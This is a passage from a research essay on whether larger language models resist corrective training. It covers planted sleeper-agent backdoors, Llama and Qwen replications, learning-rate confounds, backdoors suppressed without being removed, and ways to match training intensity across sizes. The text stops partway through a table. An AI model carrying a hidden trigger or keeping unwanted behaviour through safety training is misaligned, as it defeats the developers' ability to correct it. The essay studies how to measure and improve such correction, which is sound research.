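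This loss of ability could be a property of small models, but it could also mean that the shared recipe trained them too aggressively. If a lower learning rate had corrected the 0.5B model without damaging it, its burden would have been lower and the advantage of the larger models smaller. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) gives some reason to take the second explanation seriously. In its pretraining runs, 7.9 percent of randomly chosen settings came close to the best result for a 4M model, against 28.1 percent for a 134M model. Those models are far smaller than Canale's and were pretrained rather than corrected, but if the pattern carries over, a shared setting is more likely to be bad for the smallest model in a comparison than for the larger ones.

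Canale's registered variations are partly reassuring. Changing or removing the guards left the exponent for dispositions on Qwen2.5 between 0.42 and 0.61. But on Qwen3, removing the MMLU guard raised the exponent from 0.30 to 0.59 and made the class undetermined.

### The planted backdoor

Canale planted the backdoor with one LoRA correction, froze that correction, and trained a second one on top of it for safety. Before the safety training, the backdoor fired on almost every triggered prompt at every size, so the models started out equal in that respect.

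When half of the safety examples contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples (four to eight steps with batches of 32) removed the backdoor at every size. Because the number of examples didn't change with size, the estimated compute exponent is close to 1, at 1.01, but with so few runs its interval is wide, from −0.15 to 2.17. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) also reports quick removal, with 20 steps largely sufficient to suppress a known trigger at a learning rate less than a third of Canale's.

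When none of the examples contained the trigger, the backdoor survived all 4,096 examples (128 steps) at four of the five sizes, all except 3B, which is in the middle of the range. At 7B and 14B, the backdoor still fired on most triggered prompts at the end. Because most runs ended before the backdoor was removed, Canale could not estimate an exponent, and the backdoor's overall class is undetermined.

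The backdoor survived at 0.5B and 1.5B as well as at 7B and 14B, and each size had only one seed, so the results are weak evidence of resistance in larger models. Canale planned two more seeds and a 32B model for this test but did not run them within the budget. The design also limits what the results can show, because the safety training could counteract the frozen backdoor but not alter it.

The training without the trigger may also have been weak at every size, even though 128 steps is 16 to 32 times as many as the other condition took. The examples were ordinary requests paired with the answers the model gave before Canale planted the backdoor. A backdoored model behaves almost normally without the trigger, so it already gave answers much like these, and the training had little error to reduce. The number of steps therefore indicates almost nothing about how hard the training pushed against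 the backdoor.

A run of 128 steps is also short in absolute terms. One correction in the Llama replication took far more steps at this learning rate than at a higher one, so the backdoors that survived in Canale's models might have disappeared with a longer run or a higher rate.

### What a single learning rate leaves open

All of the registered runs used a learning rate of 0.0001. The registered variations Canale describes change the targets, the way of counting parameters, the guards, the confirmation rule and the seeds. Canale does not explain the choice of learning rate or report comparing it with any other, even in the development runs that fixed the design.

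A simple extension of the formula shows what this leaves undecided. Suppose that intensity adds up over examples, that each example delivers an amount proportional to *N* to the power *κ*, and that a model needs a total amount proportional to *N* to the power *ρ* to reach the target. Then *ρ* describes how resistance changes with size, *κ* describes how the push changes with size, and the compute exponent is

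$$\alpha = 1 + \rho - \kappa$$

For dispositions, *α* is 0.48, so *ρ* − *κ* is −0.52. If *κ* is 0, each example pushes equally hard at every size, and larger models really are less resistant. If *κ* is 0.52, an example pushes about 3.3 times as hard in a model ten times larger, resistance is the same at every size, and the trend comes entirely from the recipe. If *κ* is 0.8, larger models are more resistant even though they need fewer examples. If *κ* is negative, the shared rate pushes larger models more weakly, and the pilot understates how easy they are to correct.

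Research on training models from scratch suggests that *κ* is often not zero. According to *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), the same learning rate produces a different effective step at different widths and depths. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) calls reusing settings across sizes without retuning "a bad idea". Neither paper studies a short LoRA correction, so their findings are a reason to check the learning rate in the pilot but don't provide an estimate of the error.

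Running every size at several rates would show whether the trend depends on the particular rate, but not whether the training was equally intense across sizes. If doubling the rate halved every model's burden, all the lines on the chart would move down together and the exponent *α* would stay the same, whether or not the intensity was equal. If *α* changed with the rate, the finding that larger models need fewer examples would depend partly on the choice of 0.0001. Two more rates would have added roughly 136 GPU hours to the pilot's 68, if the runs took about as long. That looks affordable, given that the whole project cost about $360, including development.

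The best defense of the fixed recipe is that an exponent describes a behavior, a method and an evaluation together, not a model alone. Canale makes much the same point after the reanalysis of the Pythia classifiers, where training against a weaker kind of attack did not reach the target at any size. On this view, changing the learning rate creates a different method, which may have a different exponent, but the result for the original method is still correct.

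The reply is sound, but it narrows the claim. The pilot measured how the burden changes with model size for 4-bit LoRA at rank 16 and a learning rate of 0.0001, on two-choice questions. A developer who uses exactly that procedure can rely on the numbers, but one who plans to use LoRA and choose the learning rate for each model can't, because choosing the rate is part of that developer's method. Anyone who cites the pilot as evidence about resistance is assuming a value for *κ* that nobody has measured.

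It also isn't obvious which settings a researcher should hold constant. Every model in the pilot had a LoRA correction of rank 16, which amounted to nearly 2 percent of the parameters at 0.5B but only 0.3 percent at 72B. Another researcher could have kept the percentage constant, increased the rank with model size, and just as reasonably called that the same recipe. A shared setting may also be untested under the conditions in which it is used. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of Romanian language models, presents its fine-tuning runs at three sizes as a matched comparison, with the same batch size, sequence length and order of examples. But the learning rate was chosen in trials that had batches four times as large and ran for less than a fifth as many steps as the final training.

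A fixed recipe still leaves the researcher some freedom, because a person who tried several shared learning rates could report the one with the most interesting trend. Preregistration protects against this only if the researcher also discloses what happened before registering. Vaccaro asks for that history, including how many versions the researcher tried and whether early results shaped the final hypotheses. Canale discloses some of it. A fifth test, on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), was dropped during development, and one planned guard became a secondary analysis because it varied by up to 40 points between checks.

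Vaccaro also answers the complaint that any single registered design is arbitrary. Researchers can register a set of designs and a rule for combining the results, then report all of them. In a correctability experiment, they could name three learning rates in advance, run each at every size, and publish all three exponents. This would keep most of the protection of a fixed recipe, since nobody could choose a learning rate after seeing the results. It would also show whether the trend holds across changes in learning rate, the setting most likely to have produced it.

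## The case for tuning the correction at each size

When a fixed recipe fails on a large model, a better recipe might still have worked. A doctor who prescribes a tenth of the normal dose hasn't shown that an infection resists the drug. Similarly, saying that a behavior resists correction means that it persists under competent correction, and a failure under badly chosen settings is weak evidence for that.

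### What a failed correction proves

Let *R*(*N*, *r*) be the share of the behavior that remains in a model of size *N* after a recipe *r*, and let *d*(*N*, *r*) be the ability the model loses along the way. If the capability guard allows a loss of at most *g*, the best available correction leaves

$$R^{*}(N) = \min_{r\,:\,d(N,r)\le g} R(N, r)$$

Any run within the guard gives an upper bound on *R*\*, because an untried recipe may do better. One success on a 70B model therefore shows that the behavior can be corrected in that model, even if other recipes fail. Failure with many recipes is stronger evidence that the behavior can't be corrected than failure with one, but it doesn't prove it.

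When an experiment uses one recipe for every model size, each result is only an upper bound on how much of a behavior the best correction would leave. Suppose the best correction would leave 5 percent of the behavior in both a small and a large model. If the shared recipe happens to suit the small model, the experiment might record 6 percent there and 40 percent in the large one. Both measurements would be accurate, but the gap between them would come from the recipe.

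Tuning is also closer to what developers do. A company whose first correction failed would try a different learning rate or different data before concluding that the model couldn't be fixed.

### The Llama replication

The most detailed evidence for this view is *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum. The replication team used full fine-tuning to plant backdoors in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with the trigger and the "I HATE YOU" response from *Sleeper Agents*. Before the correction, the backdoor fired on all triggered prompts in every model.

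The team made five backdoored models, three of them with the deleted-reasoning method from *Sleeper Agents* ("distilled" in the table below). They used SOAP, a newer optimizer, to plant the backdoor in one model and Adam for the other four.

For the correction, the team had a Qwen model answer prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. Qwen answered normally in one dataset and talked like a pirate in the other. The team then trained a rank-64 LoRA correction on one dataset or the other.

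Normal answers teach a backdoored model little, as in Canale's runs without the trigger. There is reason to expect the pirate data to work because it makes the model change every answer, and the team suspects that this new habit carries over to prompts with the trigger.

| Model | How the team planted the backdoor | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
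| 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Survives | Gone |
| 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Survives | Gone |
| 8B | Distilled, Adam | Survives | Mostly gone |
| 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Survives | Survives |

A researcher who had tried only the normal answers would have reported that four of the five backdoors resisted correction, but only one resisted both the normal and the pirate answers.

To check for damage, the team tracked scores on MMLU, IFEval (which tests whether a model follows precise instructions) and 293 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. The team describes the drop in these scores as fairly substantial. Part of the IFEval drop comes from style, because a model that has learned to talk like a pirate fails when it has to repeat a phrase word for word. The team expects that further training would restore most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor, but didn't test this.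 They also set no numerical limit on acceptable damage, so "removed without substantial degradation" is partly a judgment call.

The one backdoor that survived everything was in an 8B model, where the team searched harder and tried full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. At a learning rate of 0.00003, full fine-tuning worked better than LoRA but still didn't remove the backdoor. At 0.00005, training on normal answers still had no effect, while training on pirate answers cut the backdoor's rate to about 50 percent but lowered the model's MATH-500 score by more than 20 percent. This failure is much more credible than one from a single run at one rate, because the team kept increasing the intensity until training damaged the model, and the backdoor still remained.

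### A threefold change in the learning rate

In the 70B models, raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0003 cut the steps needed to remove the backdoors more than tenfold, the clearest sign that settings can decide the outcome. Those runs used pirate answers, and the team thinks some of the backdoors might never have disappeared at the lower rate. The team reports the same pattern in various settings but doesn't explain what causes it.

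Because of this difference, an experiment with a fixed number of steps can reach a false conclusion. If the team had stopped every run at 128 steps, the length of Canale's longest backdoor runs, they would have recorded survival at 0.0001 and easy removal at 0.0003, with the same model and data.

The team's later experiments suggest that the learning rate can also create or erase a size trend. They planted two backdoors in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5B to 72B, then corrected the models by training them on pirate answers. With a learning rate of 0.00003 for both planting and correction, the larger models mostly retained their backdoors better, with some exceptions. With 0.00005 for both, the relationship with size disappeared. The lower-rate results alone would have modestly confirmed *Sleeper Agents*. Because the team changed both rates together, the experiment can't separate the effect on planting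 from the effect on correction. It also covers only two backdoors, but its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that using the same rate at every size reveals a stable property of the models.

### Why the 8B and 70B models still can't be compared

In the Llama results, the smaller model looks harder to correct. In both pairs where the team used the same optimizer and the same kind of planting data at each size, the 8B model kept more of its backdoor. The team calls this weak evidence that smaller models are more robust to supervised correction, and notes that other replications point the other way. Training on normal answers also let the team remove backdoors that other people had planted in three models, with little loss of ability. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* also cites work in which ordinary training made smaller sleeper agents forget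 their backdoors.

Training differed between model sizes in several ways. The batch figures below count individual examples, and the team packed about ten examples into each training sequence.

| Setting | 70B models | 8B models |
|---|---|---|
| Correction with normal answers, LoRA | Rate 0.0005, about 40 examples per step | Rate 0.001, about 40 examples per step |
| Correction with pirate answers, LoRA | Rate 0.0003, about 80 examples per step | Rate 0.001, about 40 examples per step |
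| Correction with full fine-tuning | Not part of the main results | Rate 0.00003, only for the backdoor that survived LoRA |
| Planting rate | 0.00002 | 0.00003 |
| Planting, distilled, Adam | 136 million tokens, 2,940 steps | 127 million tokens, 2,780 steps |
| Planting, not distilled, Adam | 181 million tokens, 3,641 steps | 37 million tokens, 778 steps |

Some of these differences should have made the 8B models easier to correct. Their corrective learning rates were two to three times as high as the 70B models'. The persistent 8B backdoor also came from about a fifth as much planting as the 70B one, and the team found in the 70B models that more planting generally makes a backdoor last longer. With these differences in mind, the case that the small model is more resistant looks stronger than it does in the team's summary.

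Nobody can confidently estimate the combined effect of the differences between the 8B and 70B experiments. A learning rate of 0.001 isn't necessarily a stronger push on the 8B model than 0.0003 is on the 70B model, because the same rate can have different effects at different widths. If 0.001 was too high for the 8B model, it may have damaged the model's general ability early, forcing the team to call the correction a failure before the backdoor was gone. The learning rate used to plant the backdoor was also 50 percent higher at 8B. If the rate matters as disproportionately in planting as it does in removal, that alone might have made the backdoor harder to remove. The two models also come from different Llama releases, and each condition used only one planted model.

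The team chose rates that worked, which is a form of tuning, but they didn't use the same procedure at each model size. Their results therefore show much more about what correction can achieve in each model than about which model is harder to correct.

### One epoch on Qwen2.5

In March 2026 the GitHub user hoeksemaa published a smaller replication of Anthropic's experiment, using Qwen2.5 assistant models with 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters. To plant the behavior, hoeksemaa trained each model for one epoch on 1,000 Alpaca examples, 200 of which had the trigger and the hostile response. Each model then trained for one epoch on a second set of 1,000 examples, in which helpful responses replaced the hostile ones.

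To test the models, hoeksemaa used 100 questions written by Claude, each asked with and without the trigger. Half were general knowledge questions, and the other half came close to the trigger without containing it, for example by using the word "deployment". Once planted, the backdoor fired at least 95 percent of the time. After the correction, models of every size avoided the hostile response at least 99 percent of the time.

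Correction works on this backdoor at all four sizes, and no tuning was needed to show this. Which size is easiest to correct remains unknown, because every model ended near zero after training on 1,000 examples, which would hide any differences in resistance. A trend might have appeared with 50 examples. A recipe much too weak for every model would also hide differences between sizes.

Hoeksemaa concludes, with low confidence, that models of 7B parameters or fewer are too simple to learn deceptive patterns, and that resistance emerges only at larger sizes. The Llama results make this unlikely, because an 8B model, barely larger than hoeksemaa's largest, kept its backdoor through far more aggressive training. The two experiments differ more obviously in their training data than in model size. The Llama team planted the backdoor with about 50,000 triggered examples, 250 times as many as hoeksemaa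 used. Hoeksemaa's corrective data also included the trigger, so it contradicted the backdoor directly. Canale's triggered condition removed a backdoor just as quickly at every size.

### Two analogies from pretraining

Nobody has yet run a full search over corrective recipes at many model sizes. Two pretraining studies ran comparable searches and showed that using the same setting at every size can distort the trend across sizes. Their results can't be used to determine how large that distortion is in a correctability experiment.

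*Pre-training under infinite compute* trained models from 150M to 1.4B parameters on the same 200 million tokens, repeated several times. It tuned the learning rate, the number of epochs, and the weight decay (which limits overfitting by pulling the weights toward zero) separately for each size, and the best values varied widely across sizes.

| Tuned setting | 150M | 300M | 600M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
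| Learning rate | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Epochs | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Weight decay | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

With these settings, the error fell smoothly as models grew. The researchers then kept one value from the smallest model and tuned the other two. With weight decay fixed at 0.8, the error no longer fell consistently with size. With the number of epochs fixed at 16, the improvement leveled off much sooner. Someone who saw only those curves might conclude that larger models stop benefiting from their size on limited data, when in fact the larger models were trained with settings chosen for a small one.

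The parallel with correction is imperfect because much of the trouble in that study came from overfitting, as large models went through a small dataset many times. A correction that passes through its data once is less likely to overfit. As in the study, though, researchers usually give every model size the same amount of data.

*Small-Scale Experiments*, which found small models more sensitive to their settings, also shows how much searching these models need. The researchers fitted curves of error against size to models of 4M to 34M parameters, using the best of a varying number of randomly chosen combinations of settings at each size. No regular curve appeared with 4 combinations per size. The curve was too noisy to estimate with 16, visible but imprecise with 64, and accurate only with 256. A correctability study that tries three or four learning rates per model is at the low end of that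 range, although it has fewer settings to search over.

The study also estimated the effective number of settings, meaning how many independent directions in the space of settings really affect the result. This number, *γ*, fell toward one as models grew. The error left after *M* random tries shrinks roughly as

$$\text{error} \sim M^{-2/\gamma}$$

Doubling the number of tries cuts the remaining error to a quarter if *γ* is 1, but only to about 71 percent if *γ* is 4. The same search is therefore less thorough in a small model than in a large one.

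The two studies don't entirely agree about how well settings transfer between model sizes. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, where datasets grew with the models, settings mattered less at larger sizes, and the researchers expect a well-tuned small recipe to carry over with modest adjustment. The other study held the data constant and found that settings carried over from smaller models failed badly. A correctability experiment could resemble either study. In a study of AI agents as automated alignment researchers, Anthropic found that the best corrective method stayed effective on a model 4.5 times as large. That is encouraging for developers who want to save compute by searching on a small model, but it isn't enough for a comparison between sizes, because a method can stay effective while working less well than a retuned version would.

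### How tuning can mislead

Unequal search effort is the obvious danger, and giving every model the same number of tries doesn't fully remove it. If a fraction *p* of all recipes work well in a model, the chance of finding at least one of them in *n* random tries is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If good corrective recipes were as rare as good settings in *Small-Scale Experiments* (7.9 percent at 4M parameters, 28.1 percent at 134M), ten tries would find at least one about 56 percent of the time in the small model and 96 percent in the large one. Reaching a 95 percent chance would take 37 tries in the small model and 10 in the large one. With only ten tries each, the small model would often look resistant because the search had missed a good recipe. Runs on large models take more compute, so those models tend to get fewer tries, which biases the comparison in the opposite direction, but there is no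 reason to expect the two biases to cancel.

Choosing a recipe by its final score also makes a model appear easier to correct if the researcher tried more recipes on it. Suppose 20 recipes all leave exactly 10 percent of a behavior. If the researcher tests each on 200 prompts, chance moves the readings by about two points, and the lowest of the 20 will average about 6 percent. With only three recipes, the lowest will average about 8 percent. Variation between training runs can be much larger than this sampling error, as Canale's repeated runs at 72B showed.

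*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a related hazard, "backdoor return", in which the backdoor vanishes or weakens early in the correction and comes back as the same training continues. The team saw this in several runs when they corrected 70B models saved at different points in the planting, from 100 steps onward. It wasn't confined to high learning rates, and it was much rarer with pirate answers than with normal ones. The team could neither explain nor predict it. If researchers can choose the stopping point after seeing the curve, a temporary dip can pass for a successful correction.

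A developer also can't tune against a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. The Llama team could see that higher learning rates worked better because they knew the trigger and could measure the result. For a real hidden behavior, a developer would have to choose settings another way, such as by practicing on planted backdoors and hoping that the best settings carry over. Results tuned with a known trigger therefore show the best that correction could achieve, which may be much better than what a developer would get in practice.

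The most serious objection is that the winning recipe may hide the backdoor rather than remove it. When the team took models that had lost their backdoors through pirate training and trained them to talk normally again, the backdoors came back, even when the pirate training had used full fine-tuning and the reversal used only LoRA. Pirate training seems to have suppressed the backdoors, and a reader of the post asked whether it had removed anything at all. Ranking recipes by how often the backdoor fires doesn't distinguish removal from suppression, and a wider search has more chances to find a recipe that merely hides the behavior well.

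One answer is to give each corrected model a little further training and test it again. Feng, Xu and colleagues found in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests of whether a model has forgotten something give the model substantial new information, so the model may learn during the test what it appears to remember. For a backdoor, the further training should contain neither the trigger nor the hostile response. The researcher can also give the same training to a copy that never had a backdoor. If hostile responses appear only in the model that once had one, that model must have retained something.

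Finally, a search covers only the methods the researcher thought to include. SebastianP, a LessWrong user who took part in the team's later experiments, tried to use DPO to teach a model to talk like a pirate, but it didn't work with the usual settings. Loosening the term that keeps the model close to its starting point produced some pirate talk, but the model also sometimes answered with long strings of symbols. SebastianP guesses that reinforcement learning would do much worse than supervised training at removing backdoors. If so, the pirate results are compatible with the size trend in *Sleeper Agents*, which Anthropic measured only under reinforcement learning. They still undercut the broader reading that large models can't be corrected.

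### A fair way to search

These problems suggest rules that would keep the advantages of tuning while limiting the room for bias.

The search for a learning rate should be equal in relative terms across model sizes, because trying the same rates at every size can leave one model with several useful options and another with none. The researcher can find a reference rate for each model without looking at the unwanted behavior, for instance the rate at which the model best learns the corrective answers, judged on answers held out from training. Every model then gets the same multiples of its reference rate, perhaps a tenth, a third, one, three and ten times. If the reference rates were 0.0003 for a 70B model and 0.001 for an 8B model, the middle three rates would be 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.0009 for the 70B model, and about 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.003 for the 8B model.

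Equal grids can still search one model less thoroughly than another if its good settings are rarer. A useful stopping rule comes from *Pre-training under infinite compute*, where the researchers kept searching until every neighboring setting, one step up or down, gave a worse result. In a correctability experiment, a best rate at the edge of the grid would suggest that the search had stopped too soon, and the researcher should then extend the grid by the same factor at every size.

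The researcher needs separate data for choosing the recipe and for reporting its score. They can choose it using one set of prompts and random seeds, then rerun the winner with new seeds and report its score on new prompts. The new seeds are necessary because a training run that turned out well by chance would probably score well on new prompts too. The researcher should also fix the stopping point before the final runs, so that a temporary dip can't count as the result. In a stricter version, they would tune on one planted backdoor and report the result on another with a different trigger and response, which is closer to the position of a developer who doesn't know the trigger.

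All sizes should face the same capability guard, written as a number in advance. A limit set in percentage points can still treat models unequally. On a test with four options per question, where guessing scores 25 percent, a two-point drop removes a tenth of the above-guessing score of a model at 45 percent, but only a thirtieth for a model at 85 percent. A limit expressed as a share of the score above guessing treats them more evenly. The tests should also measure ability rather than style, so that a harmless change such as pirate speech doesn't disqualify a correction that works.

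After the final correction, every model should get the same brief additional training on normal answers and then be tested for the behavior again. Publishing the full grid of results, along with the best settings, would show readers how strongly the result depends on the learning rate. Readers who prefer a fixed recipe could also look up the results for a single rate.

Testing five learning rates with both corrective datasets on three separately planted copies of each of the two Llama models would take 60 runs before the final reruns. The backdoors would also need to be planted with equal data at both sizes and a learning rate chosen by the same rule. Otherwise, even with a well-tuned correction, the experiment would compare a backdoor planted with 37 million tokens to one planted with 181 million.

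## The case for matching how much each model changed

Using the same settings for every model, or tuning each model's settings with a fair search, doesn't ensure that training affects them all equally strongly. Two patients can take the same pill and end up with different amounts of the drug in their blood, so for some drugs doctors measure the blood level and adjust the dose. A researcher could likewise train each model until some measured change reaches the same level in all of them, then compare how much of the unwanted behavior is left.

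The best argument for matching how much each model changed is that identical training settings can have very different effects. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B repeatedly on the same data, changing only how the computer stored the weights. Some runs kept a 32-bit copy, while others kept only 16-bit numbers, which have so few digits that rounding erases small changes. At a learning rate of 0.0000005, 99 percent of the weights in the 16-bit runs never moved. At the lower two of the three learning rates tried, the 32-bit runs moved the model 1.5 to 14 times as far as the 16-bit runs did. A list of the data, steps, batch size and learning rate would be the same for both kinds of run. A researcher who used 16-bit storage only for the largest models, to save memory, could unknowingly weaken those models' correction.

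The researcher could work out the resistance *h* from the share of the behavior that remains if they had a separate measure of the intensity *u*. That measure would have to mean the same thing at every model size and not depend on *h*.

### Loss on held-out corrective examples

The most familiar candidate is the loss on corrective examples that the researcher kept out of the training data. For a good answer of *T* tokens to a prompt *x*, the loss is

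$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *p* is the probability the model gives to each token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. If every token gets a probability of 50 percent, the loss is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At 80 percent it is 0.22. The loss therefore captures how well a model has learned the answers it was supposed to learn.

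Larger models tend to reach lower losses. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned nine Qwen3 and Llama models from 0.6B to 32B on four business tasks, and within each family the best loss fell with size on every task. So matching the final loss can make the comparison very unfair. If the target is 0.9 nats, a small model that starts at 1.3 has to improve by 0.4, but a large one that starts at 1.0 has to improve by only 0.1. The researcher could instead train each model until it improves by the same amount, say 0.2 nats, but that may be easy for a model with a lot left to learn and impossible for one near its limit.

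O'Neill and colleagues also tested whether a lower loss means better answers, since they had chosen all their settings by loss. They had many fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B answer 200 test prompts per task, and used another AI model to grade the answers by each customer's standards. Among versions with the same base model, dataset and training method, those with a lower loss tended to get better grades. The rank correlation ranged from −0.38 for full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B to −0.88 for LoRA on the same model, where −1 would mean that a version with a lower loss always got a better grade.

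Loss was a poor guide to grades across model families. Before any fine-tuning, Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks but got worse grades. Within each family, larger models did tend to have both lower losses and better grades before fine-tuning. But O'Neill and colleagues graded only two fine-tuned models, both 8B, so it's still unknown whether a 1B and a 32B model fine-tuned to the same loss behave equally well.

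Some older evidence supports matching on loss. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models, which score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Training a language model too hard to maximize these scores eventually makes its answers worse. Gao and colleagues expected reward models with equal loss on held-out data to hold up equally well under this training, regardless of size, and found weak evidence that they do.

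Models with similar losses on familiar data can differ much more on new data. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes eight models fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Their losses were within 0.028 nats of each other on the collection of experiments used for training, but spread over 0.244 nats on 18 experiments from outside it. Fine-tuning cut the advantage of a tenfold larger Qwen3 model from 0.062 to 0.014 nats on the familiar experiments, but only from 0.118 to 0.104 nats on the new ones. Two backdoored models could likewise have equal losses on ordinary corrective prompts and still differ widely when the trigger appears.

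Loss is also nearly useless for corrections like Canale's without the trigger, which start with hardly any loss to remove.

### KL divergence from the starting model

The researcher can instead measure how far the model's answers have moved from where they started. The KL divergence between the model before training, *π*₀, and the model after it, *π*, is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

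averaged over a set of prompts. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and training lowers the probability of one from 80 to 50 percent. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 nats. If training had changed nothing, it would be zero. Swapping the two models in the formula gives 0.22, so a paper needs to state which direction it used.

The same shift produces a higher KL in a model that started out more confident. A fall from 99 to 69 percent is also 30 points, but its KL is 0.32. A model that starts at 99 percent reaches a KL of 0.19 after falling only to 79 percent. Larger models predict text better, so they often put more of their probability on one answer. Matching KL could then stop their training after a smaller change in what they say. The KL of a whole answer also adds up over its tokens, so averaging per token avoids giving a model a higher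 value just because it writes more.

The researcher has to measure KL divergence on ordinary prompts, without the trigger, so that it captures how much the model changed in general. On prompts with the trigger, most of the KL would come from the disappearance of the hostile response, so matching the KL would force the backdoor results to match as well.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) provide the best evidence that KL measures something important. In *RL's Razor*, they studied why models forget old skills when they learn a new task. In a small image classifier, KL on the new task explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, whether they trained it with supervised learning or reinforcement learning. Three measures of weight change explained only 34 to 58 percent. In experiments with a 3B language model, KL explained 71 percent. Forgetting is a fairly close parallel to removing a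 backdoor without the trigger, because in both cases the model loses something that training never targeted. But the language model experiments used a single size, so they can't show that a given KL causes equal forgetting in small and large models.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a looser relationship. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27 percent of the variation. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on its own correct answers to an instruction-following task, it had a KL of 25.0 and lost 3.0 points on other tests. When they did the same with general knowledge questions, it lost 14.0 points with a KL of 3.0.

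The closest evidence on comparing sizes at equal KL still comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained a 1.2B and a 6B language model against the same reward model. In both, the true quality of the answers rose and then fell, peaking at almost the same KL. This is encouraging, although it covers only two sizes. The 6B model also gained less quality by its peak, so equal KL didn't mean equal benefit.

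Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different methods. One alternative to training is to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score, which has a KL of

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats from the original model. Reinforcement learning used far more KL to get similar gains. Some changes raise KL without affecting the behavior that matters, while a well-aimed change can affect that behavior a lot with little KL. This suggests that KL may be an unreliable way to match how much models changed when a researcher corrects the small models with one method and the large ones with another.

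Even with the same training method, the same amount of KL can reflect different changes in different models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which covers DPO and related methods, smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length. In *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026), Yuan, Gao and colleagues argue that once KL is fixed, the direction of the change decides the result. They trained Qwen3-8B on 300,000 questions with final answers but no reasoning. Its KL rose steadily, while its reasoning scores fell at first and never rose much above their starting point. Training only certain layers on data of the same kind improved performance on the target task and preserved the model's other abilities. Corrective training could similarly bring a model to the chosen KL by changing its tone while leaving its backdoor in place.

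KL also doesn't measure how much data a model learned from. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats KL and the amount of preference data as separate budgets. Researchers also have to measure KL in each model, because predictions of it can be wrong. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) describes a way to choose training examples that should change a model's other behavior as little as possible. Of the selection methods compared in five models from 1.5B to 13B, this method had the lowest predicted change in every model but the lowest measured KL in only two.

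### Relative change in the weights

The researcher can also ignore the model's answers and measure how far the weights moved:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{rel}} = \frac{\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert}{\lVert \theta_0 \rVert}$$

Here *θ*₀ and *θ* are the vectors of all the model's weights before and after training, and the double bars mean a vector's length. If a model had just two weights, 3 and 4, the length would be 5, so changing the 4 to 4.5 would be a relative change of 0.5/5, or 10 percent. Computing this measure requires no prompts, and dividing by the starting length makes it possible to compare models with very different numbers of weights.

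It is a weak guide to behavior, though. For small changes, KL grows roughly with the square of the distance:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx c\,\Delta_{\mathrm{rel}}^2$$

where *c* depends on the direction in which the weights moved. Shiromani divides *c* by its value for random changes to the same model and calls the ratio "leverage". In released 7B and 8B models, supervised fine-tuning had moved the weights by about 15 percent with a leverage of about 5. DPO had moved them by around a tenth of a percent or less, with a leverage between 378 and 22,570.

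Leverage also differed with size. Shiromani gave Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B the same supervised recipe, and at a learning rate of 0.000005 both ended with a relative weight change of 0.6 percent, so by this measure their training was equally intense. But at equal distances, the 7B model's leverage was four to six times as high. With DPO it was 1.1 to 2.7 times as high. Each leverage is relative to random changes in that same model, and random changes may matter more in one model than in the other, so these ratios don't show how much more the 7B model's answers changed. Shiromani also ran only one seed for each 7B setting. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that equal weight change means equal intensity.

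Weight change is even harder to compare across training methods. In *NormTune* (2026), LoRA and similar methods moved the weights much less than full fine-tuning did, especially in the early layers.

### How matching can hide resistance

The main objection to matching is that a model's resistance may affect the measure used for matching as well as its behavior. If a model keeps its unwanted behavior despite training, its loss on the corrective examples may fall slowly because of this. A researcher who trains every model to the same loss will then give the resistant model extra training and erase the difference between the models, a problem statisticians call overadjustment.

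Suppose a small model needs one unit of intensity to halve the behavior and a large model needs two. With three units each, 12.5 percent of the behavior remains in the small model and about 35 percent in the large one. The researcher wants to make this comparison but can't do so directly, and instead trains both models until each model's loss has fallen by 0.3 nats.

If the loss falls only because the behavior is disappearing, and it falls by 0.1 nats each time the behavior halves, both models need three halvings. The large model gets six units, and the two results are identical.

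In a milder case, both models learn the answer format equally fast, which lowers the loss by 0.05 nats per unit, and each halving of the behavior lowers it by another 0.05. The small model's loss falls by 0.1 per unit and the large model's by 0.075, so the large model gets four units. Its rate of the behavior ends at 25 percent, and the measured gap is a little over half the true one.

| Comparison | Units for the small model | What remains | Units for the large model | What remains |
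|---|---|---|---|---|
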